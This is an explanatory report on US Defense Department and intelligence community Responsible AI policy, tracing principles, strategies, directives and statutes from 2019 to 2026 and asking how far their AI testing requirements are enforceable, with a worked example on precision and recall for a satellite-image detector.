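# Responsible AI in United States Defence and Intelligence: From Principles to Testing Requirements

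## The agencies, the documents and their legal force

Responsible AI is the US Department of Defense's name for its approach to designing, developing, fielding and using artificial intelligence in line with a set of ethical principles. The US intelligence agencies have a parallel set. Since 2019 both have published principles, strategies, guides and orders. Two recurring commitments are that developers should consider threats to a system from the start of a project and that someone should keep testing the system throughout its life. Officials must obey some of these documents and may ignore others, and some allow a senior official to grant exceptions.

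### The agencies

The Department of Defense (DoD) is the US defence ministry. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as a secondary designation under an executive order. A "DoW Instruction" is therefore the same kind of document as a "DoD Instruction". The department consists of "components", such as the military services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies.

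The Intelligence Community (IC) consists of 18 US intelligence organisations, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates. Several, including the National Security Agency, are also part of DoD, so both DoD and IC rules apply to them.

In 2018 DoD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to speed up its use of AI. It dissolved the centre in 2022 and gave its role to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a term used for both the officer and the office. According to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, the CDAO writes Responsible AI policy, and the components find their own staff and money to carry it out. The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, until August 2025, when DoD moved the office down a level to report to the Under Secretary for Research and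 Engineering.

That Under Secretary also oversees the office for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is separate from both, and Congress created the post by statute. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the Director as the Secretary's senior adviser on operational testing.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress and can recommend changes but not order them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it made seven recommendations about DoD's AI strategies, inventory and collaboration. DoD agreed with all seven, and GAO has since closed six as implemented. The remaining recommendation is that DoD define who is responsible for what. DoD issued a charter for the CDAO in November 2024, but by August 2025 it had not published the directive that was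 to set out the components' roles. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DoD to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

### The life cycle of an AI system

Auditors and agencies count AI by "use case", a specific setting in which an agency uses an AI system. CDAO officials told GAO that DoD had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. Outsiders have limited information about them, partly because DoD is exempt from the inventory that other federal agencies must submit, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI.

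One well-known example is Maven, a DoD project from 2017 that finds and labels objects in imagery and video. A system of this kind passes through several stages, which together make up its life cycle:

1. Planning: the agency decides what the system is for and what could go wrong.
2. Data collection: staff gather images and label what they show.
3. Development: engineers train a model on those images and build it into a larger system.
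4. Testing: testers measure performance against stated requirements.
5. Fielding: the agency puts the system into real use.
6. Monitoring and updating: staff watch how it performs and revise it.
7. Retirement: the agency withdraws it.

Official documents divide an AI system's life cycle differently. GAO's accountability framework for AI has four stages: design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, has the same first three stages but ends with use. In practice the stages repeat, because an update returns the system to development and it then needs testing again. The manual therefore extends testing into "operations and sustainment", when troops are already using the system.

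### Why machine learning is harder to test

Programmers write the decision rules of conventional software by hand, so a tester can read and check each one. A machine-learning model derives its rules from patterns in training data, and engineers often cannot read those rules from the finished model. Training also involves chance, and the Department of Defense warns testers that the same training data can produce different models on different runs.

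Failures are also hard to predict because a model's performance can depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways its developers did not anticipate. A vehicle detector trained on desert images might do badly in snow, or on a truck parked under unfamiliar netting. Testers cannot try every possible image, and DoD's developmental test office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. An adversary can search for an input that makes the model fail, and needs to find only one.

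Test results also go out of date. Retraining a model can fix one error and introduce another, and even compressing it to fit on a smaller computer can alter its behaviour. Results can also become outdated through what engineers call concept drift, when the model stays the same but the world changes, for example because an opponent buys new vehicles.

The manual's main safeguard against misleading results is to divide the data into four datasets. Developers use one to train the model and another to tune it. They share a third with testers to assess what the trained model can do. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three and includes unfamiliar conditions. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A significant gap is that it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement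 learning (training by trial and reward). DoD plans to add them when test procedures mature.

### Developmental and operational test

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational testing evaluates whether the system works for its mission when representative users operate it under realistic conditions. For cybersecurity, for example, those conditions may include operators, maintainers, network defenders, help desks, training and the other systems that exchange data with the one under test (Department of Defense, 2023).

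A system can pass technical tests but still fail operational ones. Suppose a detector meets its specification by finding 95% of the vehicles in a set of test images, but raises so many false alarms that tired analysts stop looking at its alerts. The unit using it is no better off. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise says that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with operational performance.

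The programme office and its contractors typically run developmental tests, while designated operational test agencies run operational tests. These agencies follow DOT&E's department-wide policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

### Kinds of document, from weakest to strongest

| Kind | Whom it binds | Who can change or waive it | What follows from a breach |
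|---|---|---|---|
| International declaration | Nobody in law; endorsing governments make a political promise | Each government, for itself | Diplomatic criticism |
| Principle | Staff of the body that adopts it, in general terms | The head of that body | Usually nothing specific |
| Strategy | Offices that receive tasks under it | The official who signed it, or a successor | Missed targets, critical audits |
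| Guidance | Nobody, unless a binding document makes it compulsory | The issuing office; users need no waiver to depart from it | Nothing by itself |
| Departmental directive, instruction or manual | All DoD components | The signing official or a superior; often a named official can grant exceptions | Discipline or a refused approval, within the chain of command |
| Presidential memorandum | The executive agencies it addresses | The President; agency heads where the text allows | The President can overrule or dismiss officials |
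| Contract clause | The company and the agency that sign | The two parties, by agreement | Rejected work, termination, a legal claim |
| Statute | The executive branch and anyone else it covers | Congress; officials only where the law allows | Unlawful conduct; Congress can cut funds and courts can sometimes step in |

The lower rows overlap more than their labels suggest. The Secretary of Defense issued DoD's ethical principles as a memorandum. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs DoD's internal rules, such a memorandum can establish policy on its own, so the principles are in form an order. Their weakness is that they are broad. The word "reliable", for example, does not specify how many errors are too many. Strategies also vary. DoD's 2023 AI strategy directed components to implement it according to their self-assessed maturity levels, while the January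 2026 strategy, also a memorandum from the Secretary, set timelines.

Department of Defense (DoD) instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre. The DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is guidance of the second kind, so a programme manager who disregards it does not break a rule merely by doing so.

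DoD's binding internal documents form a hierarchy. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary signs directives, which assign responsibilities, run to at most 12 pages and contain no procedures. (Under secretaries can sign some charters.) Senior officials called Principal Staff Assistants sign instructions, which set policy in their fields. Manuals supply the detailed procedures. The Department of War's January 2026 list of Principal Staff Assistants includes DOT&E and the under secretaries but not the CDAO, so the CDAO's superior would presumably have to sign a new instruction on AI.

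These DoD rules are easier to cancel than to make. The standard timetable allows at least 160 working days to review and publish a new one and 51 to cancel one. Officials must check every year that each rule fits the current administration's policies. The rules apply only within the department, so DoD must publish a regulation to direct the public or another agency.

Some of these documents also allow exceptions. DOT&E can approve departures from the AI testing manual for systems on its oversight list. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review required by Directive 3000.09, DoD's policy on autonomous weapons.

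A presidential memorandum can apply to several agencies, but a President can rescind it at any time. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence, rescinded a 2024 memorandum from the previous administration and its associated guidance. It also contains a standard clause under which it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. If an agency skips a test that such a memorandum calls for, a soldier or a citizen cannot sue under the memorandum.

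Contract clauses bind the companies that build most of the technology, which a DoD directive cannot do directly. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn NSPM-11's policies into contract requirements. A clause ranks high in legal force because either side can take a dispute to a tribunal, but it covers only one purchase and someone has to remember to include it. DoD officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as useful contract terms on testing, because DoD policy did not require it.

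Statutes are the hardest of these documents to undo, but a statute about AI need not require testing. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, concerns notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09 and leaves the power to waive with DoD.

### What makes a testing requirement enforceable

Lawyers usually call a rule enforceable if a court can compel someone to follow it. Hardly any rule on testing military AI would qualify, because few outsiders could bring a case and many of the facts are secret. A test that looks inside government is more informative. From here on, a testing requirement counts as enforceable if it has four parts:

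1. A named duty. A particular official or organisation must carry out the test. Wording matters here: the AI testing manual requires a test of the AI model itself, but lists performance under adversarial attack among the things that this test "may include".
2. A measurable standard. Someone fixes the pass mark before the test begins. The manual leaves a model's performance metrics to each programme's own requirements process.
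3. An independent tester. The people who judge the system neither built it nor answer for its schedule.
4. Someone able to stop fielding. An official can refuse approval and make the refusal stick. Directive 3000.09 comes close for the weapons it covers, since it requires approval before formal development and again before fielding, as AGORA's copy of the directive shows. A waiver weakens this part, especially if the official who grants it also wants the system in use.

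When DoD issued the manual in December 2024, Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code barred major weapon programmes from moving beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial operational testing. Although this was a strong statute, it did not require programmes to pass the test, and it did not bar the use of weapons that had not completed it.

### Main documents, 2019 to 2026

The status of two entries below has changed or may soon change. NSPM-11 replaced the October 2024 memorandum and gave DoD 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the version of Directive 3000.09 that it announced in January 2023. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain.

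| Date | Document | Issuer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | AIM Initiative | ODNI | Strategy |
| February 2020 | AI Ethical Principles | DoD | Principle |
| July 2020 | Principles of AI Ethics and AI Ethics Framework for the IC | ODNI | Principle and guidance |
| May 2021 | Memorandum on implementing Responsible AI | DoD | Departmental memorandum |
| June 2022 | Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway | DoD | Strategy |
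| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems (update) | DoD | Directive |
| February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | State Department | International declaration |
| November 2023 | Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy | DoD | Strategy |
| November 2023 | Responsible AI Toolkit | CDAO | Guidance |
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 | President | Presidential memorandum |
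| December 2024 | Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 | DOT&E | Instruction and manual |
| December 2024 | Defense authorization act for 2025, Section 1066 | Congress | Statute |
| February 2025 | Developmental test guidebook for AI-enabled systems | DoD | Guidance |
| September 2025 | Developmental test guidebook for autonomous systems | DoD | Guidance |
| December 2025 | Defense authorization act for 2026, Section 1061 | Congress | Statute |
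| January 2026 | AI Strategy for the Department of War | DoD | Strategy |
| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | President | Presidential memorandum |

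## The 2019 AIM Initiative and the intelligence agencies' ethics framework

The intelligence agencies published the first of these documents on 16 January 2019, when ODNI released *The AIM Initiative* (2019), a strategy for bringing AI into the work of the whole IC. AIM stands for "Augmenting Intelligence using Machines". The strategy is a plan for adopting AI quickly and keeping an advantage over rivals, notably Russia and China. It is not an ethics code, although it includes a few pages on how AI systems fail and how agencies should test them. The IC's ethics principles followed in July 2020, and its first directive on AI in January 2025.

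### Why ODNI wrote the AIM strategy

The agencies were collecting far more data than their analysts could examine. ODNI cited a Cisco forecast that global web traffic would grow from 1.2 zettabytes in 2016 to 3.3 in 2021 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). It also cited a 2017 estimate by Robert Cardillo, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that if collection kept accelerating, it would take more than 8 million analysts to process all the satellite and aerial imagery by 2037.

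ODNI wanted one strategy for the whole community because the agencies were competing with each other for the same few AI specialists. Machine learning also needs large sets of labelled data, which agencies tended to keep to themselves, and a common computing infrastructure. The strategy has four investment objectives:

1. Immediate and ongoing: build the shared data and computing that AI depends on, and study how adversaries use AI.
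2. Short term: adopt the best commercial and open-source AI tools.
3. Medium term: invest in AI assurance and in "multimodal" AI, which combines different kinds of data, such as video and intercepted audio.
4. Long term: fund basic research on "sense-making", meaning systems that can interpret information in context.

AI assurance is evidence that a system works as intended and withstands failure and attack. ODNI argued that the agencies should pay for it themselves because private companies had little incentive to. But the detailed plan for the third objective covers only multimodal AI and data sharing between intelligence disciplines. The only specific research task on assurance is a line about vulnerabilities and standards under the first objective.

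The strategy also has "guiding principles", mostly about management. One is that a machine-learning model belongs to the whole community and not to the agency that trained it. Others concern hiring, partnerships and the need to be bold. ODNI promised to consult civil liberties and privacy staff when it wrote new policies, and in the same paragraph promised a legal effort to remove barriers to sharing information so that they would not slow technical progress.

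### What the AIM strategy asks for on assurance

ODNI wanted agencies to address assurance and adversarial AI (how AI systems behave under attack) "in parallel with AI systems", starting while engineers are building a system. It reasoned that fooling an algorithm takes considerably less effort than developing one.

Intelligence systems also "must account for failure modes", the ways they can go wrong. ODNI gave the example of an image classifier that makes a mistake after a very small change to its input, and cited research on attacks that alter a single pixel. It concluded that people need to stay involved. Classifiers can also fail without an adversary. One trained on photographs taken from the ground may fail on images taken from above, which is a serious problem for an agency that works with satellites.

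The most demanding passage concerns critical decisions, such as how to classify a document, who should receive it, or anything on which lives depend. For these, ODNI wanted systems to offer "some degree of proof of correctness" as well as transparency. In computing, a proof of correctness usually means a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. It is hard to see how that could work for an image classifier, since nobody has a formal specification of what a truck looks like. ODNI acknowledged that very little theory existed to predict when machine-learning systems would fail. The passage therefore reads more like a research goal than a requirement a project could have met in 2019.

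ODNI's advice on ordinary testing was more practical. It complained that too many AI projects started without metrics, so nobody could tell whether they were succeeding. It said agencies should define metrics "up front", "establish rigorous testing regimes and schedules", and evaluate performance continuously after fielding to catch concept drift. ODNI also warned that the leading machine-learning software had been written for scientists, without considering cyber security.

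This is sensible advice, but it has none of the four parts of an enforceable testing requirement:

- Most duties fall on "the IC" as a whole. The Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence and a committee of senior officials sponsor the strategy, but nobody in particular has to test a given system.
- There are no thresholds. A project should have metrics, but ODNI did not set a minimum score or name anyone who should.
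- There is no compulsory independent tester. ODNI listed national laboratories and federally funded research centres as places that could verify algorithms, but no project has to use them.
- There are no sanctions. A project that skips testing can still go into use.

### The six principles of 2020

On 23 July 2020 ODNI published the Principles of AI Ethics for the IC and a longer AI Ethics Framework. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence (DNI), had approved both. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), data scientists, privacy and civil liberties officers and others developed the framework together.

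The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* are six commitments:

1. Respect the law and act with integrity. Agencies will respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and comply with the law and with policies on privacy and civil liberties.
2. Be transparent and accountable. They will tell the public and their customers about their AI, within the limits of security, and identify who is responsible for its outcomes.
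3. Be objective and equitable. They will take active steps to find and reduce bias.
4. Keep development and use human-centred. They will apply human judgement, especially when an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties.
5. Make AI secure and resilient. They will use best practices to maximise reliability, security and accuracy, and to limit an adversary's influence.
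6. Draw on science and technology. They will work with researchers inside and outside government.

The fifth commitment comes closest to a promise about threats and testing, but under "best practices" each agency decides what is good enough. The principles also add no legal authority. They "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies", and set out general norms for applying existing rules.

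### The questions in the ethics framework

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) is a guide for staff who buy, build, use or manage AI. It consists mainly of questions in ten groups. The examples below are paraphrased from each group.

| Group | Examples of what a team should ask |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Could a method without AI reach the same goal at lower risk? What harm would false positives and false negatives do? |
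| Legal obligations | Which laws, agreements and contracts govern the data? Does combining datasets create new legal or classification risks? |
| Human judgement | At what points must a person take part in the decision? Do the accountable people know that they are accountable? |
| Bias | Are the data complete and representative? How much bias, and of what kind, is acceptable? |
| Testing | What level of performance is necessary? Did anyone test for security threats at every level of the software? |
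| Versions | Could an auditor tell which version was in use at a given moment, and which data it drew on? |
| Documentation | Which uses did the designers not intend? How often should someone check the model? |
| Transparency | How would the team answer a reader who asks, "How do you know this?" |
| Periodic review | How often should someone review the system? How much drift from its original performance is acceptable? |
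| Stewardship | Who maintains the system? If someone raises a concern, who can limit or stop its use? |

Intelligence agencies deliberately bias their models towards foreign intelligence targets and away from information about Americans. The framework's questions on bias therefore cover only "undesired bias", which could weaken the analysis, harm individuals or affect civil liberties.

Threats appear at several points in the life cycle. Before fielding, a team should consider ways to make a model more robust against adversarial attacks. The accountable person should also have a plan for later changes in the model's accuracy, whether caused by an adversary or by an ordinary change in conditions.

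The ethics framework's instruction on testing is much firmer than the rest. Before deployment, staff must test every system for accuracy in an environment that controls for known and reasonably foreseeable risks. But the framework is "not a checklist", and it says some of its concepts may not apply in every case. It is also only guidance, with no penalty for skipping the test.

### How a team might answer one question

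Suppose a team of imagery analysts wants a model that flags satellite images containing mobile missile launchers. Under the framework, the team should consider what level of performance it requires, given the system's purpose and risks. The framework lists precision, recall and accuracy as possible metrics.

Imagine that the team receives 10,000 images a day and 20 of them show a launcher. The model flags 18 of those 20. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,980 images, or about 100. Its scores are:

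- Recall, the share of launcher images that the model finds: 18 out of 20, or 90%.
- Precision, the share of flagged images that really show a launcher: 18 out of 118, or about 15%.
- Accuracy, the share of all images that it labels correctly: about 99%.

Accuracy would be a poor metric here because launchers are so rare that a model that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. The team could raise precision by raising the threshold for flagging a launcher, but the model would then miss more of them. Choosing the required level of precision means deciding whether false alarms or missed launchers matter more.

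A useful written answer might look like this:

- Purpose: the model decides which images an analyst sees first. An analyst decides what each image shows.
- Required level: at least 90% recall and 15% precision, on images from places and seasons that were not in the training data.
- Reason: a missed launcher could leave commanders without warning. A false alarm costs an analyst about a minute, so 100 of them take less than two hours a day.
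- Test: the date, the version of the model, the number and source of the test images, the results and the name of the tester.
- Limits: what the team will tell readers about launchers that the model may have missed.
- Approval: the mission manager who accepted these error rates, and the date of the next review.

The reliability of a recall estimate depends heavily on the number of test images. If the test contains only 20 launchers and the model finds 18, a 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 68% to 99%. If the model finds 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. The framework does not call for a confidence interval, so a team could truthfully record "90%" after testing on only 20 launchers.

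Writing all this down sets a pass mark before the test begins, which is an improvement on launching a project without metrics. But the team chooses the pass mark, and could write 60% instead of 90% and still have answered the question. The framework also includes a question about how the results were independently verified, which the team can answer by saying that they were not.

### Later statutes and the 2025 directive

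The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023, enacted in December 2022, requires the DNI to set AI policies for the IC and to keep them consistent with the ethics principles and framework, "or any successor guidance". The requirement is codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It applies to the DNI, not to the teams building AI systems. The DNI can also replace the guidance, so Congress did not fix its content. The Act's stated aim, much like that of the AIM strategy, is to "accelerate and increase" the adoption of AI.

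A year later Congress was more specific, giving the DNI until 22 December 2024 to issue policies with minimum guidelines for evaluating models. The guidelines could, for example, set out when agencies should retrain or retire a model, how to enforce performance targets in contracts, and when to test for vulnerability to attack.

ODNI was by then drafting its first directive on AI. In August 2024 John Beieler, the IC's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that the rules were meant to hold up regardless of who was in charge. Avril Haines, then DNI, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI later amended the directive to remove the role of the IC's diversity office, reflecting the new president's executive orders, but left the testing provisions unchanged.

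ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) binds all the IC's agencies. Its main provisions on ethics and testing are:

- Ethics: each agency must apply safeguards for civil liberties and privacy, which must include "adherence" to IC guidance such as the principles and the framework.
- Approval: each agency must have a process for approving an AI system for a particular use.
- Testing: each agency must test for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals that it chooses.
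- Audit: each agency must periodically audit its own AI, and its own staff must be able to verify the results.
- Records: once the IC's Chief AI Officer has designated a central registry, agencies must register their models there.
- Human control: staff must be able to challenge and reject what an AI system recommends, and they remain accountable for the analysis.

The directive therefore made the 2020 guidance an obligation, though only as a safeguard for civil liberties and privacy. The guidance is a list of questions, and it is unclear what adhering to them involves. An agency might comply just by answering them, even if its answers are weak.

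Each agency must appoint a Chief AI Officer to oversee its AI, but the agency itself chooses the testing interval, approves the system and audits the result. It can also waive the minimum risk practices, though it must report the waiver within three days to the IC's Chief AI Officer, who must make it available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. The directive does not expressly allow either official to overturn the waiver.

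ODNI also issued interim guidance in November 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as chatbots. The guidance was the first attempt to apply the existing rules on information about Americans to these models. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that this is legally difficult because the rules were designed for databases, whereas a model encodes features of its training data as patterns. AGORA summarises the guidance's requirements as lawful acquisition, safeguards for information about Americans and regular reviews.

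The strongest provisions on testing date from December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the amended law, which now requires the IC's Chief AI Officer to establish standards for testing models in proportion to risk. These standards must include benchmarks for common tasks such as machine translation and object detection. The officer must also set standards for secure environments where agencies can test models before acquiring them. The head of each agency must track and evaluate how the agency's AI performs, including its safety and fairness.

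This could eventually supply the measurable standard that the earlier documents lack, but Congress set no deadline for the testing standards and did not require a model to reach a benchmark before an agency uses it.

### What still applies

The statute still refers to the principles and the framework, and ODNI includes ICD 505 in its list of directives. ICD 505 took its impact assessments and minimum risk practices from the October 2024 presidential memorandum and a companion framework. The White House replaced both with NSPM-11 in June 2026 without mentioning ICD 505. The directive also rests on statutes, so it probably remains in force, but some of its provisions, such as those on waivers from the minimum practices, now refer to requirements that no longer exist.

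Agency heads must update their policies to match the new memorandum. ODNI was already developing a policy framework and standards in March 2026 to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). In October 2026 Jay Clayton, who as the current DNI is responsible for the IC's AI rules, also took charge of AI policy at the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

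The CIA also emphasises speed. Ratcliffe, who approved the 2020 principles and now directs the agency, said in mid-2026 that it "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). His remarks suggest that this emphasis on speed is likely to put pressure on testing schedules, though they do not contradict the principles, which never promised an absence of risk.

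### Inspectors general and the limits of outside review

Each department has an Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog that can examine classified programmes. The 2023 Act required these offices to audit how the intelligence agencies were carrying out the Act's AI provisions, and several of them published their results between December 2024 and April 2025.

The findings mostly concern slow adoption. The title of Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) gives the main finding for the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) called for more progress at the Department of Energy, which was primarily responsible for 2 of the Act's 13 requirements. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence*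 (2024) covered two law enforcement agencies with intelligence roles. According to FedScoop, the auditors found that the FBI had taken steps consistent with ODNI's guidance but had been held back by shortages of money and technical staff.

These audits provide some evidence that agencies pay attention to ODNI's guidance, but weaker evidence about testing. Their stated objectives concern compliance with the Act and barriers to adoption, and a finding that an agency follows guidance does not show how often its models are wrong.

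Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. DIA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) is a public summary of an audit of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It discloses that the full report of December 2024 made ten recommendations. The audit's objective included assessing whether the agency's AI was "secure and reliable", which makes the full findings more relevant to testing than most.

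ICD 505 also keeps most of the useful records inside the government. The model registry is open only to the IC. Waivers go to officials at ODNI, and the civil liberties officer's annual report goes to the DNI. If a model could reveal classified data that it has processed, its outputs normally take the highest classification of any of that data, so the results of testing it would often be classified too.

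There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If an agency published the conditions in which its launcher detector fails, an opponent would know how to hide a launcher. But secrecy would also hide a failure to test the detector properly. An outsider can read the ethics framework's questions but cannot normally find out whether a team answered them, what pass mark it chose or whether the system met it.

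That leaves inspectors general, ODNI's own staff and the congressional intelligence committees to check on the public's behalf. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, argues for strengthening that kind of review. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen writes that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" and asks Congress to write assurance requirements into law and fund independent evaluation.

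## The Pentagon's five principles and the procedures for applying them

DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020, five months before the intelligence agencies published their own six. The principles apply to all of the department's AI, from weapons to office software. To put the principles into practice, DoD added a memorandum, a set of worksheets, a list of 64 tasks and an online toolkit between 2021 and 2023.

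### Project Maven and the Defense Innovation Board

The principles followed a dispute over Project Maven, for which Google had supplied image-recognition software. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from the project and stay out of military work. In June Google announced that it would not renew its contract. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and other companies took its place.

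In July 2018 DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outsiders that advises the Secretary of Defense, to propose ethical principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Board. The timing suggests that Maven was one reason for the request, but the Board wrote in *AI Principles*, the supporting document for its recommendations, that DoD's ties with universities and companies had already been weakening for thirty years. Meanwhile, private companies had come to hold most of the talent and data that DoD needed for AI.

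The Board spent 15 months developing the principles. It held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and invited comments from the public, though a government shutdown forced it to cancel the public session at Harvard. The experts included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The Board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also "cross-examined" a draft for operational problems.

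In October 2019 the Board published five principles and twelve recommendations. Several recommendations concerned testing. The Board said DoD should define benchmarks for reliability, improve its test methods, classify its uses of AI by risk, and assess whether it was implementing the principles properly.

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted a revised version of the principles four months later. In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, officials stressed that the principles covered both combat and non-combat uses. JAIC's *A Closer Look* explains that the JAIC, then DoD's central AI office, was to coordinate their implementation.

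### What the principles require

The Board wrote its principles as goals, using "should". DoD changed "should" to "will", which is firmer, but also shortened the text and narrowed some of the commitments.

"Responsible" means that people remain answerable for AI systems. The Board wanted "human beings" to exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for a system's development, deployment, use and outcomes. DoD's version applies to "DoD personnel", so it does not directly cover contractors. It adds care to judgment but omits outcomes, so an official could accept responsibility for using a system while disputing responsibility for what followed. The law of war still applies to commanders.

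"Equitable" means that DoD will take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The Board had written "avoid" instead of "minimise", but only for bias that would harm people, so DoD set a lower target and applied it more widely. The Board did not use the word "fair" because armed forces do not want a fair fight. It also thought some bias was desirable, such as a targeting system's bias towards enemy combatants and away from civilians. It expected the principle to matter more for software such as a promotion system, which could learn old prejudices from past decisions.

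"Traceable" means that DoD's methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit, and that the people involved must have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The Board expected this understanding of "technical experts", but DoD changed the phrase to "relevant personnel", which could include a commander who relies on the system. The Board's suggestions included datasheets recording how and when data was collected, and logs showing who used a system and for what purpose. Testers need records like these to tell whether a set of test images is new to the model.

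The "Reliable" principle contains the main commitment to testing. Each AI capability will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness will be subject to testing within those uses throughout its life cycle. The Board's draft had referred to a "domain of use", which suggests both a system's task and the conditions in which it works. The draft had also asked for tests of "robustness", meaning the ability to keep working when conditions change or someone interferes. DoD replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Testing effectiveness is useful because a robust system may still not help anyone, but a system that is effective in clear weather can fail in fog. Deliberate attacks still fall under "security".

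"Governable" means that engineers will design a system to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people will be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The Board's draft specifically mentioned escalation, but DoD dropped the reference. The Board worried that opposing AI systems could react to each other too quickly for diplomats to intervene, and suggested the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model. Even the Board's draft did not require that every AI system can be shut down completely. DoD already has weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI could have constrained DoD.

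Together, "reliable" and "governable" describe a sensible sequence: define the use, test the system for it, monitor the system in service and stop it if it goes wrong. They also suggest specific tests, such as whether an operator's stop command works over a poor radio link. But neither principle names a tester, requires the tester to be independent or sets a pass mark. "Governable" comes closest to the fourth part of an enforceable requirement, someone able to stop fielding, but it only calls for the ability to switch a system off and gives no one the duty to do so.

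The Board considered traditional testing methods insufficient for some machine-learning systems, especially those that keep learning in use, and thought it might be impossible to test every interaction between several AI systems. It also wanted the amount of testing to depend on the stakes, and suggested that a system posing no risk to life, well-being or property might need no assurance. The adopted principle instead makes every system subject to testing, but gives no indication of how much.

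### From principles to procedures

Four documents turned the principles into tasks, questions and records:

| Document | What goes in | What record comes out | Who checks it | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, May 2021 | The five principles | An implementation plan and reports on staffing and purchasing | The JAIC, through a working council | Yes, for the offices that receive tasks |
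| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines, November 2021 | Details of a project from the company and its DoD partners | Completed worksheets for planning, development and deployment | The unit's programme manager and specialists | Only if a contract makes it so |
| Implementation Pathway, June 2022 | The memorandum's six tenets | 64 assigned tasks, and the tools and policies that result | The CDAO coordinates | Yes, for the offices that receive tasks |
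| Responsible AI Toolkit, November 2023 | A project's requirements, data and risks | Saved answers and a list of concerns to track | Mainly the project team itself | No |

#### The 2021 memorandum

In the May 2021 memorandum the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles and set out six "foundational tenets" for applying them:

1. Governance: set up oversight in each component and across the department.
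2. Warfighter trust: train users, and create a framework for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. Product and acquisition life cycle: develop tools and guidance for managing risk from purchase onwards.
4. Requirements validation: include Responsible AI in the requirements for AI systems.
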